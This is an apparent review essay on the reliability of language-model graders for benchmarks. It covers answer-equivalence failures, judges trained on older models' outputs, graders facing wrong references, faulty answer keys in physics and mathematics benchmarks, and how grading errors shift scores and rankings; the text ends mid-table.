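The brackets on the right mean "round up to a whole number". GPT-5 mini accepted the answer and Omni-Judge rejected it. Nothing about the two expressions suggests that they are equal, so the natural first step is to try some values:

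| n | Terms of the sum | Total | n(n + 1)/3 | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 7 | 6.67 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Five matches are encouraging but don't prove anything about n = 6. In a well-known counterexample, straight lines join every pair of n points on a circle. The lines divide the disc into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for n = 1 to 5, which looks like doubling, but the maximum for six points is 31, not 32.

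The two expressions here really are equal, and the proof is short once one sees where the smaller term changes. The term 2i − 1 is the smaller one, or they are tied, as long as i is at most (n + 2)/3. Let k be (n + 2)/3 rounded down. The sum then consists of the first k odd numbers, which add up to k², followed by the whole numbers from n − k down to 1, which add up to (n − k)(n − k + 1)/2. What remains depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3:

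- If n = 3m, then k = m and the total is m² + m(2m + 1) = m(3m + 1), which is exactly n(n + 1)/3.
- If n = 3m + 1, then k = m + 1 and the total is 3m² + 3m + 1. Here n(n + 1)/3 is 3m² + 3m + 2/3, which rounds up to the same number.
- If n = 3m + 2, then k = m + 1 and the total is (m + 1)(3m + 2), again exactly n(n + 1)/3.

A good undergraduate could find this, but it is a different kind of task from noticing that 1/2 is 3/6. The two mathematicians consulted a panel of five language models before they settled the case. (One of the five was GPT-5, which had written the answer.)

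Still, a grader doesn't need a proof to reach a correct verdict. If the expressions differ at one value of n, they aren't equivalent. Agreement at several values is good evidence that they are, since a wrong formula usually fails within the first few values. For some kinds of expression, enough matches prove equivalence. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d values, so d + 1 matches show that they are the same. In this example, matches at n = 1 to 9 would be enough, because for each remainder both expressions are quadratic in m, and three values determine a quadratic. Knowing that nine values are enough takes expertise, but checking them takes only arithmetic, which a grader could do with a short program.

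Omni-Judge's published explanations contain no such checks. In the flask example, it treated a difference in notation as evidence that the candidate had reached a different conclusion. In one of the proof problems left out of the main comparison, the task was to "prove or disprove" that a certain circle exists. GPT-5 answered "True" and gave a proof, and the reference was "Proven: such a circle S exists." Omni-Judge wrote that both answers had the same truth value but marked GPT-5's wrong because the word "True" doesn't mention the existence of a circle.

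### Ability, room to reason and training

Ballon and colleagues attribute the problem to a capability gap in their title, *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, but their two graders also differed in several other ways, any of which could have produced the same result.

Gao and colleagues made Omni-Judge by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 17,600 of GPT-4o's verdicts. They had asked GPT-4o to write the candidate's final answer, then the verdict, then a justification. A model that has learned this format gives its verdict before it writes any reasoning, so Omni-Judge can't first write out the fifteen minimums needed to check the sum for n = 1 to 5. Ballon and colleagues also limited its output to 300 tokens. GPT-5 mini reasons before it replies, and Ballon and colleagues gave it a reply format that puts the reasoning before the verdict. They also gave the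 two graders different prompts.

A grader's ability matters up to a point. Gao and colleagues trained three versions of Omni-Judge from models of different generations and compared their verdicts with GPT-4o's. The version built on Llama-2-7B agreed with GPT-4o only 45.5% of the time. The one built on Llama-3-8B, a model of nearly the same size, agreed 89.8% of the time, and the final version 91.3%. Training couldn't make up for the oldest model's weakness, but the last upgrade raised agreement by only 1.5 percentage points.

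The evidence for a capability gap between Omni-Judge and the candidates is weaker. If such a gap caused its failures, Omni-Judge should have marked the strongest candidates least accurately. But Kimi, the second strongest by GPT-5 mini's marks, had no change in score, while Claude, the weakest, lost 4.4 points. An unchanged score can hide errors that cancel out, so Omni-Judge may have had as much difficulty with Kimi's answers as with Gemini's. The results from 2024 are just as uneven. Omni-Judge agreed with GPT-4o on 95.8% of answers from Mathstral-7B, one of the weaker candidates, 82.2% from Llama-3.1-70B, which was only slightly better, and 91.8% from o1-mini, the strongest.

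Its agreement with a stronger grader also held up over time. In 2026 it agreed with GPT-5 mini on 91.9% of GPT-5's answers, nearly the same as the figure for o1-mini's answers two years earlier. Raw agreement makes the later result look better than it is, because GPT-5 got far more of the problems right than o1-mini, which had solved 61%. But the grader does not seem to have become outdated as the models it grades have improved.

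GPT-5 mini fits this explanation even less well. OpenAI sells it as a faster and cheaper version of GPT-5, so it is presumably weaker, yet it was at fault in only three of the 84 audited cases. Ballon and colleagues don't report how many of the problems either grader could solve, so the size of the capability gap is unknown. Other small models have also handled difficult equivalences, including Qwen3-4B, which is half the size of Omni-Judge, in work by Aggarwal and colleagues.

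Response length could also account for some of the pattern. Omni-Judge's context of 4,096 tokens had to hold its instructions, a worked example, the problem, the reference, the response and its own report. The GPT-5 responses that Ballon and colleagues print run from 11 to 796 tokens. If Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude wrote longer responses, some may not have fit. The audit covered only GPT-5's answers, so it can't explain the much larger drops for the other three models.

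To test these explanations separately, an experimenter could keep the prompt and the answers the same and either let an 8-billion-parameter model reason before its verdict or make GPT-5 mini give its verdict immediately. The comparison would be most informative on correct answers rewritten into forms increasingly different from the reference.

### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Omni-Judge was trained on answers from models that solved at most 61% of the problems, and then had to mark answers from models that solved 80% or 90%. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of change under controlled conditions in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, although their graders had no reference answer. Each grader saw a question and two responses from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to choose the better one.

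The researchers sorted nine models into two groups. The weaker group solved 17% to 26% of a set of Olympiad-style mathematics problems on the first attempt, and the stronger group 42% to 50%. They then trained three graders on responses from one group or the other, using three common training methods. A grader scored a point only if it chose correctly with the responses in both orders, so random guessing would give 25%. These are the results on new questions for the method that combined imitating good verdicts with learning to prefer them to bad ones:

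| Grader | Untrained, weaker models' responses | Untrained, stronger models' | Trained on weaker, tested on weaker | Trained on weaker, tested on stronger | Trained on stronger, tested on stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 27.8% | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8% | 29.1% | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral-24B | 40.8% | 38.0% | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

With all three methods, every grader trained on the weaker models' responses did 0.9 to 6.2 points worse on the stronger models' responses. Training on the stronger models' responses instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that graders need up-to-date training data.

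In Singh and colleagues' published full results, however, the untrained graders also did worse on the stronger models' responses, by an average of 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained graders. Out-of-date training on verdicts can't explain the untrained graders' drop, and neither can the questions, which were the same for both groups of models. Stronger models probably make mistakes that are harder to spot.

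Training data did have some effect of its own. Graders trained on the stronger models learned something specific to those models' responses. They scored about 4 points higher on them than graders trained on the weaker models did, and about 1 point lower on the weaker models' responses. Stronger candidates had a much smaller effect outside mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, which mixes subjects, no grader trained on the weaker models lost more than 1.8 points.

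Not all of this applies to matching, since a matcher doesn't have to find the mistake in a derivation. Unfamiliar ways of writing a correct answer could still confuse a matcher trained on older models' outputs, and this experiment doesn't test that.

New questions were a bigger problem than stronger candidates. After training on the stronger models' responses, Mistral-24B scored 81.3% on fresh responses to questions it had seen in training and 71.1% on new questions. Training on a question's marked right and wrong responses probably teaches the grader something about the correct answer, which gives it a partial reference.

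### Results by subject and by grader size

If graders fail because of the form of an answer, training them on many forms should help. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *xVerify*. They wrote three to five equivalent versions of each mathematical reference answer and used more than a thousand patterns to vary the sentences in which candidates state their final answers. They trained 14 graders with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 43,000 examples. All 14 scored above 95% on the team's own tests, one of which used unfamiliar question sets and included answers from four models absent from the training data.

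Li and colleagues later tried four of these graders on university-level and competition questions that QwQ-32B, an open-weights reasoning model, had answered. In chemistry they passed between 94% and 97% of the right answers. In mathematics they passed only 54% to 65%. (The mathematics figures for the smallest and largest of the four change places exactly between two of the published tables, so it isn't clear which of them did better.)

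QwQ-32B was one of the four unfamiliar models in Chen and colleagues' own test, so a new candidate model doesn't explain the poor results in mathematics. The questions are a more likely cause, because Chen and colleagues' tests also include multiple-choice and classification questions, which are easy to match and can raise an average however difficult formulas are judged. Chemistry answers are probably more often names and numbers, while an answer in advanced mathematics can be an expression with many equivalent forms, though subject is only a rough guide to the form of an answer.

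Larger graders weren't reliably better. When given the full response, the 9-billion-parameter xVerify agreed with the experts on 91.0% of answers, only about two points more than the 0.5-billion-parameter version. Among general-purpose models that could reason at length, Qwen3-14B reached 91.1%, ahead of Qwen3-8B (84.4%) and Qwen3-32B (84.7%). Its lead was larger on mathematics alone, where it reached 85.4%, compared with 70.8% for Qwen3-8B and 74.7% for Qwen3-32B.

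The most demanding of these collections is the one that Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, put together. It has 500 answers in each of five fields. In each field 350 are real model responses, and the other 150 are synthetic answers, which language models produced by rewriting references into equivalent forms. The researchers favored answers on which five language models had disagreed about the match, and human experts decided the labels. The graders listed here, apart from xVerify-8B, could reason before giving a verdict:

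| Grader | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Biology | General questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 74.6% | 88.0% | 89.0% | 90.4% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 76.4% | 61.0% | 81.8% | 85.2% | 73.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.2% | 59.8% | 79.4% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 74.4% |
| xVerify-8B | 72.8% | 55.6% | 80.8% | 83.6% | 83.0% | 75.2% |
| SCI-Verifier-4B | 86.2% | 77.4% | 83.2% | 90.8% | 89.4% | 85.4% |

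These percentages would be much higher on ordinary answers, because the researchers deliberately chose contested ones. Comparisons within the table are still useful. Physics was the hardest field for nearly every grader, and mathematics was usually next. Even GPT-5 misjudged a quarter of the physics answers, so a grader far stronger than Omni-Judge will still get some equivalences wrong.

Comparing the two Qwen3 models isolates the effect of size fairly well. The larger model has nearly sixty times as many parameters, although it uses only about a tenth of them for each token, and it scored 1.2 points higher. GPT-5 scored about ten points higher than both, so ability mattered, but parameter count was a poor measure of it.

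Zheng and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict consistently raised accuracy across models of different sizes on two earlier collections. But models that reasoned at greater length did not always grade better. GPT-OSS-120B wrote an average of 110 tokens per verdict and scored 81.2%, more than five points higher than Qwen3-235B, which wrote an average of 4,601. The gain in these tests seems to come from working through the comparison at all before deciding, a step that Omni-Judge's format prevented.

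SCI-Verifier-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that Zheng and colleagues trained to reason briefly about whether answers are equivalent, matched GPT-5 at grading. It is very unlikely to solve the problems as well as GPT-5, so this result counts against the view that a grader must be as capable as the models it grades. But its training examples came from the same process that produced the test, including the same kinds of rewriting. The xVerify graders appeared just as strong on their own team's tests, but rejected more than a third of the correct mathematics answers on another team's.

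## When the grader or the candidate is at odds with the reference

A grader that recognizes every equivalent form of an answer can still give the wrong verdict if it doesn't accept the reference or if the reference is wrong. It will repeat the references' errors if it follows them strictly, but it may ignore correct references if it relies on its own knowledge.

### Graders that reject the reference

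*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 13 graders respond when the reference contradicts their own knowledge. The questions came from NQ-Open and PopQA, which cover general knowledge; SciQ, which covers basic science; and FreshQA, which includes facts that change over time. For each question, the researchers kept the original reference and added a false one. GPT-4o then wrote a one-sentence answer to match each reference.

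Two references and two answers give four pairings. For example, when the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is Shere Khan and the false one is Bing Russell, a name taken from the answer to another question. If the prompt gives Bing Russell as the reference, the grader should pass the answer that names Bing Russell and fail the one that names Shere Khan. With the original reference, it should do the opposite.

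These are results on SciQ when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as one person's name for another's:

| Grader | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, false reference | Passed answers that matched the false reference | Passed true answers that contradicted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
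| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 47.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

(The two pass rates for the larger reasoning model imply an accuracy of 84.5%, slightly below the published 85.2%.)

With a false reference, GPT-4o marked nearly every answer wrong, as if an answer had to be true and also match the reference. Its accuracy was near 50% for this reason, not because it was guessing. The small reasoning model accepted most answers that were either true or matched the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B came closest to ignoring the reference and grading by the facts, which would give an accuracy of 0% here.

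Random swaps are often absurd, and a person who saw Bing Russell in the answer key might also suspect a misprint. Lee and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 write plausible false references, such as one saying that Iceland is made up of "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes". GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ then fell only from 99.1% to 77.1%. Across the four collections, its accuracy fell by 8 to 22 points with plausible references and 27 to 49 with random ones. Mistakes in real answer keys are usually plausible, so the smaller losses better reflect what happens in a benchmark.

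To test whether graders are simply bad at working from a false reference, the researchers took the questions on which a grader's own answer differed from the original reference and used that answer as the false reference. On NQ-Open, the grader was then about as accurate with the false reference as with the original. It can therefore apply a false reference that matches its own answer, and it also graded well with the original references even though they contradicted its answers. This is encouraging for small graders, because it suggests that when a grader gets a question wrong, it probably has low confidence in its answer and readily accepts a correct reference. That fits the large gains that Krumdick and colleagues measured on such questions.

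Other results also suggest that graders are most likely to depart from the reference on familiar subjects. Accuracy fell less on questions about fast-changing facts than on other questions, and it fell more when the false reference was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one.

### Whether a bigger grader helps

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models grow and reflects a fundamental limitation of current graders. The first claim holds for ordinary models. On SciQ with random swaps, Qwen-2.5 lost 42 points at 7 billion parameters, 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion, while Llama-3.1 lost 48 at 8 billion and 41 at 70 billion.

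The reasoning models' results don't fit the conclusion that the limitation is fundamental. The ordinary version of Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, while the reasoning version lost 14. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection with either kind of swap. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still lost 40 points on SciQ, only four fewer than its ordinary version, but it lost 3 to 15 points on the other three collections. A cheap grader is therefore still risky when the questions cover familiar facts.

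Asking an ordinary model to reason is not a substitute. When the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, its loss on SciQ grew from 49 to 66 points with random swaps but shrank from 22 to 18 with plausible ones. They read 50 cases in which this prompt turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had overridden the reference with its own knowledge. In the Mowgli case, it noted that the reference was incorrect and marked the matching answer wrong. Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference worked better but still left a loss of 34 points.

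All these figures measure agreement with the reference. Since the swapped references were false, every verdict scored as an error was factually correct, so GPT-5's 95.3% means it gave a factually correct verdict less than 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues created these references on purpose, but real benchmarks also contain false references.

### An answer key with missing answers

Ballon and colleagues blamed the dataset for 14 of 100 disagreements. Eleven of those involved wrong or incomplete references, and three involved badly posed problems.

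One problem asks, "in explicit form", for all ordered pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, because 9 × 2 − 1 = 17, 9² + 2² = 85, and 85/17 = 5.

The dataset's worked solution shows how the other pairs went missing. Let k be the quotient, so that m² + n² = k(mn − 1). For given values of n and k, this is a quadratic equation in m whose two roots add up to kn. If m is one root, the other is kn − m, which is also a positive integer, so one solution leads to another. The worked solution considers only the pair with the smallest sum and shows that one of its numbers must be 1. Setting n = 1 gives

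(m² + 1)/(m − 1) = m + 1 + 2/(m − 1),

which is a whole number only if m is 2 or 3, and k is 5 in both cases. The argument finds the smallest pairs correctly but then stops. Replacing (m, n) with (5m − n, m) turns (2, 1) into (9, 2), then (43, 9), and so on without end. Starting from (3, 1) gives (14, 3), (67, 14) and another endless chain.

GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all pairs of positive integers with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1). It is doubtful whether this equation alone counts as a solution. It states that the quotient is always 5, but it still defines the pairs by a condition they must satisfy, and the problem asked for an explicit form. GPT-5 also gave a rule for producing the pairs, using two sequences. One starts with 1, 2 and the other with 1, 3, and each later number is 5 times the previous one minus the one before that. Any two neighbors in either sequence form a solution, in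 either order, and there are no others. Most mathematicians would probably accept this, though a strict one could ask for the formula in powers of (5 ± √21)/2 that the rule implies. Ballon and colleagues count the answer as correct and complete.

GPT-5 mini marked the answer wrong, and its explanation named (2, 9) and (3, 14) as extra pairs missing from the reference. One division would have shown that either pair belonged there, but the prompt told the grader to treat the reference as correct. Omni-Judge marked the answer correct because the four reference pairs were among the pairs GPT-5's equation produces. It was right by luck, since the same reasoning would have led it to accept "all pairs of positive integers".

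By Ballon and colleagues' count, GPT-5 mini gave the wrong verdict in nine of the 14 dataset errors and Omni-Judge in five. GPT-5 mini was far more reliable in the other cases. The sample is small, but it makes sense that a grader that follows references more faithfully would make more mistakes when they are bad.

The sample leaves out every case in which both graders followed a bad reference, so the 14% is not an estimate of how many references are wrong. The problems with missing diagrams show how often such cases can occur. For 28 of these 61 problems, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

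### Mistakes that strong candidates have exposed

Even experts make mistakes when they write references for research-level questions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right. The researchers at first thought it had got several more wrong, but when they consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The corrected solutions all matched the model's answers.

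A poor grader can't explain these cases, because the researchers didn't use a language model as the grader. They specified values for the physical quantities so that each formula became a number. A corrected reference is very unlikely to match the model's number by chance. But some of the physicists had used AI tools on their problems, so an error shared by a model and a reference could have gone unnoticed.

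Physicists found many more faults in the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), specialists reviewed the 98 questions on which the grader had failed every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. They attributed 86 of the failures to the question or the reference, eight to the model and four to the grader. At least 86 of the 202 questions in the set (43%) were therefore faulty.

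Many of the 86 may have had a correct reference for one reading of the question, because the count includes ambiguous questions and missing assumptions. For example, a question from CritPt, another physics benchmark, asked for the lowest energy of a magnetic system but didn't say which of two standard sets of operators to use. The operators in one set are half as large as those in the other, and each term in the energy multiplies two of them, so the two answers differ by a factor of four. The specialists also gave each case a single label and checked the question and reference first, so a case with a faulty question or reference counted as a fault in the benchmark even if the model had made a mistake as well.

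Across six physics benchmarks, they attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to the benchmark, 95 to the grader and 19 to the model, though they couldn't count grader errors on two of the six. All but seven of the grader errors came from two benchmarks with rule-based graders. So language models were fairly good at comparing answers with references on these physics questions, and bad questions and references caused more of the apparent errors.

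In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used domain experts and repeated attempts by several models to check all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They approved 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The revisions include corrections to questions and worked solutions as well as to answers. On the text-only questions where the team changed the question or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%.

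One of the corrections is debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question is what acceptance rate to expect if the same model does both jobs. The original reference was "less than 1", on the grounds that the two steps use different numerical routines and round differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer measuring a real system might still prefer the original.

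Easier benchmarks have similar faults. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from 15 older benchmarks to several models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They call the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks. One faulty question mentions 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the reference answer is 2.

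Wrong references like this were much rarer than bad questions. In the 14 benchmarks without images, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions as ambiguous, contradictory or otherwise flawed, and corrected 26 reference answers. In the reading-comprehension sets, the usual problem was that a question had too many acceptable answers to list.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measures how often references omit correct answers. The researchers used EVOUNA, a collection of trivia answers from five AI systems, each labeled right or wrong according to a list of references. People then fact-checked a sample of these answers without seeing the references. About 30% of the sampled answers that EVOUNA marks wrong were factually correct, while about 4% of those it marks right were factually wrong. For trivia, a match is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right,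 but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

### Obeying or overruling the reference

A grader that always obeys will repeat these errors, but overruling the reference requires the expertise that the reference was supposed to replace. A simple model shows how much. Suppose a reference is right with probability r, and the grader's own answer is right with probability a, independently of the reference. The grader would correctly overrule a bad reference in a(1 − r) of cases and wrongly overrule a good one in r(1 − a). Overruling does more good than harm only if

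a(1 − r) > r(1 − a), which simplifies to a > r.

Letting the grader overrule the reference would help only if the grader were right more often than the reference, and then it would hardly need one. If 95% of references are right and the grader can answer 60% of the questions correctly, then in every 100 questions it would correct three bad references and overrule 38 good ones. A grader that always followed the reference would keep all five bad references, which is much less harmful.

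But a grader doesn't have to apply one policy to every question. It could overrule the reference only when it can prove the reference wrong. To show that the list of pairs (m, n) is incomplete, it needs to find one missing pair and check it with one division, which a small model can do. But finding a subtle error in an unpublished physics calculation may take as much skill as doing the calculation. The relevant ability is therefore refuting a particular reference, which may be easier than answering the question from scratch.

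The same formula applies to disagreements between the reference and the candidate. If a candidate is right 98% of the time and references 90%, the reference alone will be wrong on 9.8 questions in 100 and the candidate alone on 1.8. This probably explains why the physicists found so few model errors. As candidates improve, a mismatch becomes a better reason to check the reference.

A candidate's answer that conflicts with the reference still needs checking, even if the candidate gives it repeatedly. In one physics question from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out that three quantities were 48, 16 and 128. The question asked for their sum, but the model added their reciprocals in all four attempts. A grader that treated the repeated answer as proof would have overruled a correct reference.

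### Longer answer lists, a "disputed" verdict and expert review

Storing several references works when there are few alternatives. Chandra and colleagues found that two of their problems left a convention unspecified, so they extended the answer key to allow the conventions that the models had used. Vendrow and colleagues expanded the lists of accepted answers for reading comprehension by hand. But a list built from the answers of today's models may still omit correct answers that later models give. EVOUNA's lists of references missed many correct answers. Adding correct answers to a list also leaves any wrong ones in place.

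A grader can instead look for outside evidence when an answer doesn't match the reference. FactForm, the grader proposed in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, accepts a match unless the answer contains a serious factual error. If there is no match, it consults a short note drawn from Wikipedia. The search uses only the question, so the candidate's answer can't influence which evidence it finds. FactForm penalized correct answers much less than a yes-or-no grader given only the references, but it was more generous to wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores for correct answers fell short of full marks by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.198 for the yes-or-no grader, and its scores for wrong answers averaged 0.073, compared with 0.027. This approach suits trivia but not unpublished physics problems, whose answers won't be on Wikipedia.

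Ballon and colleagues recommend allowing verdicts other than right and wrong. GPT-5 mini listed the extra pairs in its explanation, and GPT-4o's reasoning identified Bing Russell as an error, but neither grader had a verdict to use when the reference seemed wrong. A "disputed" verdict would pass that information on to a person. Graders could also record the reason for the dispute, as Zhao and colleagues did when they sorted their grader's remaining disagreements with the labels. For each of the 689 uncertain questions, Zhai and colleagues record why it is uncertain and what kind of specialist could settle it.

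Benchmark builders shouldn't simply drop the disputed answers. In development tests for FactForm, "cannot judge" was one of the verdicts graders were least likely to repeat when they marked the same answer again, and 79% to 89% of the answers that received it were correct. Dropping these answers would mostly discard correct ones, and chance would partly determine which.

Expert review can resolve disputes, and it is easiest before a benchmark is released. Contributors to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of mathematics questions, had to write out their solutions, which led several to find mistakes. Many also revised their questions, and sometimes their answers, after seeing the models' replies. Contributors whose questions no model solved then checked them again. Reviewing only some of the questions can also help. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, the researchers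 reviewed only the multiple-choice questions that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answers in the key of a high-school exam with 25 multiple-choice questions.

Specialists are scarce, though. Ansari and colleagues could review only 56 of CritPt's 70 problems because they lacked experts in the other areas. Their reviewers also saw the model's responses, and a well-written response may have persuaded some of them that an adequate question was ambiguous. People disagree even about trivia. Agreement between the two people who checked facts for the FactForm study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, and a third person had to settle 44 of their 400 cases.

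Reviewing only mismatches also misses questions on which the candidate and the reference make the same mistake. Vendrow and colleagues note that this makes their error counts lower bounds. The FactForm study avoided this by having people label all 167 answers on which FactForm disagreed with any of three reference-based graders, plus 233 chosen at random from the other 831. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the whole set gives an estimate for all the answers, and the random group can reveal errors that all the graders share.

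## What grading errors do to a measured score

A benchmark usually reports one number for each candidate, the share of its answers that the grader passed. This number includes the false accepts and leaves out the false rejects. Let p be the candidate's true accuracy, s the share of its right answers that the grader passes, and f the share of its wrong answers that the grader passes. The measured accuracy m is then

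m = p·s + (1 − p)·f

and the error in the score is

m − p = (1 − p)·f − p·(1 − s).

False accepts raise the candidate's score by the first term, and false rejects lower it by the second. These effects can largely cancel, which is how Omni-Judge could disagree with GPT-5 mini on 8% of GPT-5's answers but give GPT-5 a score only 1.1 points lower.

The errors cancel exactly when the candidate's true accuracy p equals f/(f + 1 − s). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a grader that passes 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. For this grader, the errors cancel at 75% accuracy. It overrates candidates below that level and underrates those above it.

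False rejects affect the measured score more as candidates improve, because there are more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to accept. At a true accuracy of 50%, the two error rates have equal weight. At 95%, each percentage point on the false-reject rate lowers the measured score by 0.95 points, while each point on the false-accept rate raises it by only 0.05.

If the grader has the same s and f for every candidate, the measured gap between two candidates is the true gap multiplied by s − f. With the error rates in Lee and colleagues' example, a true lead of ten points would be measured as six. As long as s is greater than f, the order can reverse only if s or f differs between the candidates.

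### How the better model can rank lower

Suppose Model B is more accurate than Model A but writes its answers in forms that the grader often fails to recognise:

| | True accuracy (p) | Right answers passed (s) | Wrong answers passed (f) | Measured accuracy (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.893 |
| Model B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.866 |

B's true lead of three points becomes a deficit of 2.7. A less harsh grader can also reverse the order, because B falls behind once the grader rejects more than about 4% of B's right answers while rejecting 1% of A's. The leader on Omni-MATH changed when Omni-Judge replaced GPT-5 mini, which shows that differences of this size occur in practice.

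Checking the grader's agreement with human markers would probably not reveal the problem. The grader is correct on 98.9% of A's answers and 93.4% of B's, and many researchers would accept either figure as validation. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a grader that agrees with the truth at rate r can shift a score by as much as 1 − r in either direction. Agreement alone therefore guarantees the order of two models only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is ten percentage points at 95% agreement. Low agreement can also be harmless. In the paper's simulation, a judge that was right only 60% of the time but erred at random ranked models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, almost perfectly.

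The most extreme reversal happens when a weak judge uses its own answers as the references. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. One candidate gets those 80 and five more right, and another gets those 80 and fifteen more right. The judge marks a candidate wrong on every question where only the candidate is right, so the first scores 95 instead of 85 and the second scores 85 instead of 95. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking always reverses completely when the questions have two possible answers and every candidate is right wherever the judge is. Correct references remove this problem, but they don't help with Model B, whose right answers the grader fails to match.

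Some benchmarks have tested whether grading errors could change their rankings. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on investment-banking work, estimated its grader's error rates from human labels and ran 500 simulations with extra errors at those rates. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 stayed first and second every time. But the error rates depended on the type of criterion and the original verdict, not on which model had done the work. So the simulations show that the top two ranks hold when errors affect all models alike, but they can't reproduce Model B's problem.

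### A few wrong references

Faulty references lower s even if the grader matches answers to references perfectly. Suppose 3% of the references are wrong and the grader rejects every right answer to those questions. A candidate with a true accuracy of 80% gets 20% of the questions wrong, and another 0.03 × 0.80, or 2.4%, are answered correctly but marked wrong. Bad references therefore cause 2.4/22.4, or about 11%, of its marked errors. At a true accuracy of 97%, 3% of the answers are wrong and 2.9% are right but marked wrong, so bad references cause about 49% of the marked errors.

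If a share w of the references is wrong and the candidate's true accuracy is p, the share of marked errors that are false is wp/(1 − p + wp). This share exceeds one half when p is above 1/(1 + w), which is about 97.1% when w is 3%. With the same w, a perfect candidate would score 97%, and all its marked errors would be false.

Vendrow and colleagues found something similar when they cleaned older benchmarks. On most of them, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faults in the benchmark. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 5% of the questions they checked were faulty, and leading models scored about 95%. This matches the arithmetic only loosely, since most of these faults were bad questions rather than grading errors. Some real failures also remained after the cleaning, and people could easily have dismissed them as noise in the benchmark.

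Bad references distort rankings less than unfamiliar answer forms do, because they affect every candidate on the same questions. In the example, they would lower Model A's score by 2.7 points and Model B's by 2.8. But a candidate that makes the same mistake as the reference gains an undeserved point, which can favor a weaker model.

### Undoing the errors

If s and f are known, the formula for the measured score can be rearranged to recover the true accuracy:

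p = (m − f)/(s − f)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For Model A it gives (0.893 − 0.02)/0.97 = 0.90, and for Model B (0.866 − 0.02)/0.91 = 0.93, which correctly ranks Model B above Model A.

The correction needs separate values of s and f for each candidate. With A's values, B's corrected score would be only 0.87. Shared values cannot fix a reversed ranking, because the correction then subtracts the same number from both scores and divides both by the same positive number, s − f. Since s − f is less than 1, the division also widens the false gap.

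Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case among biology questions from MMLU-Pro. The candidates were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judge, Mistral Large, decided whether each candidate's reasoning led to the right answer. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's right responses but only 74.6% of Gemma's. These are estimates of how far Gemma was ahead of Qwen:

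| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
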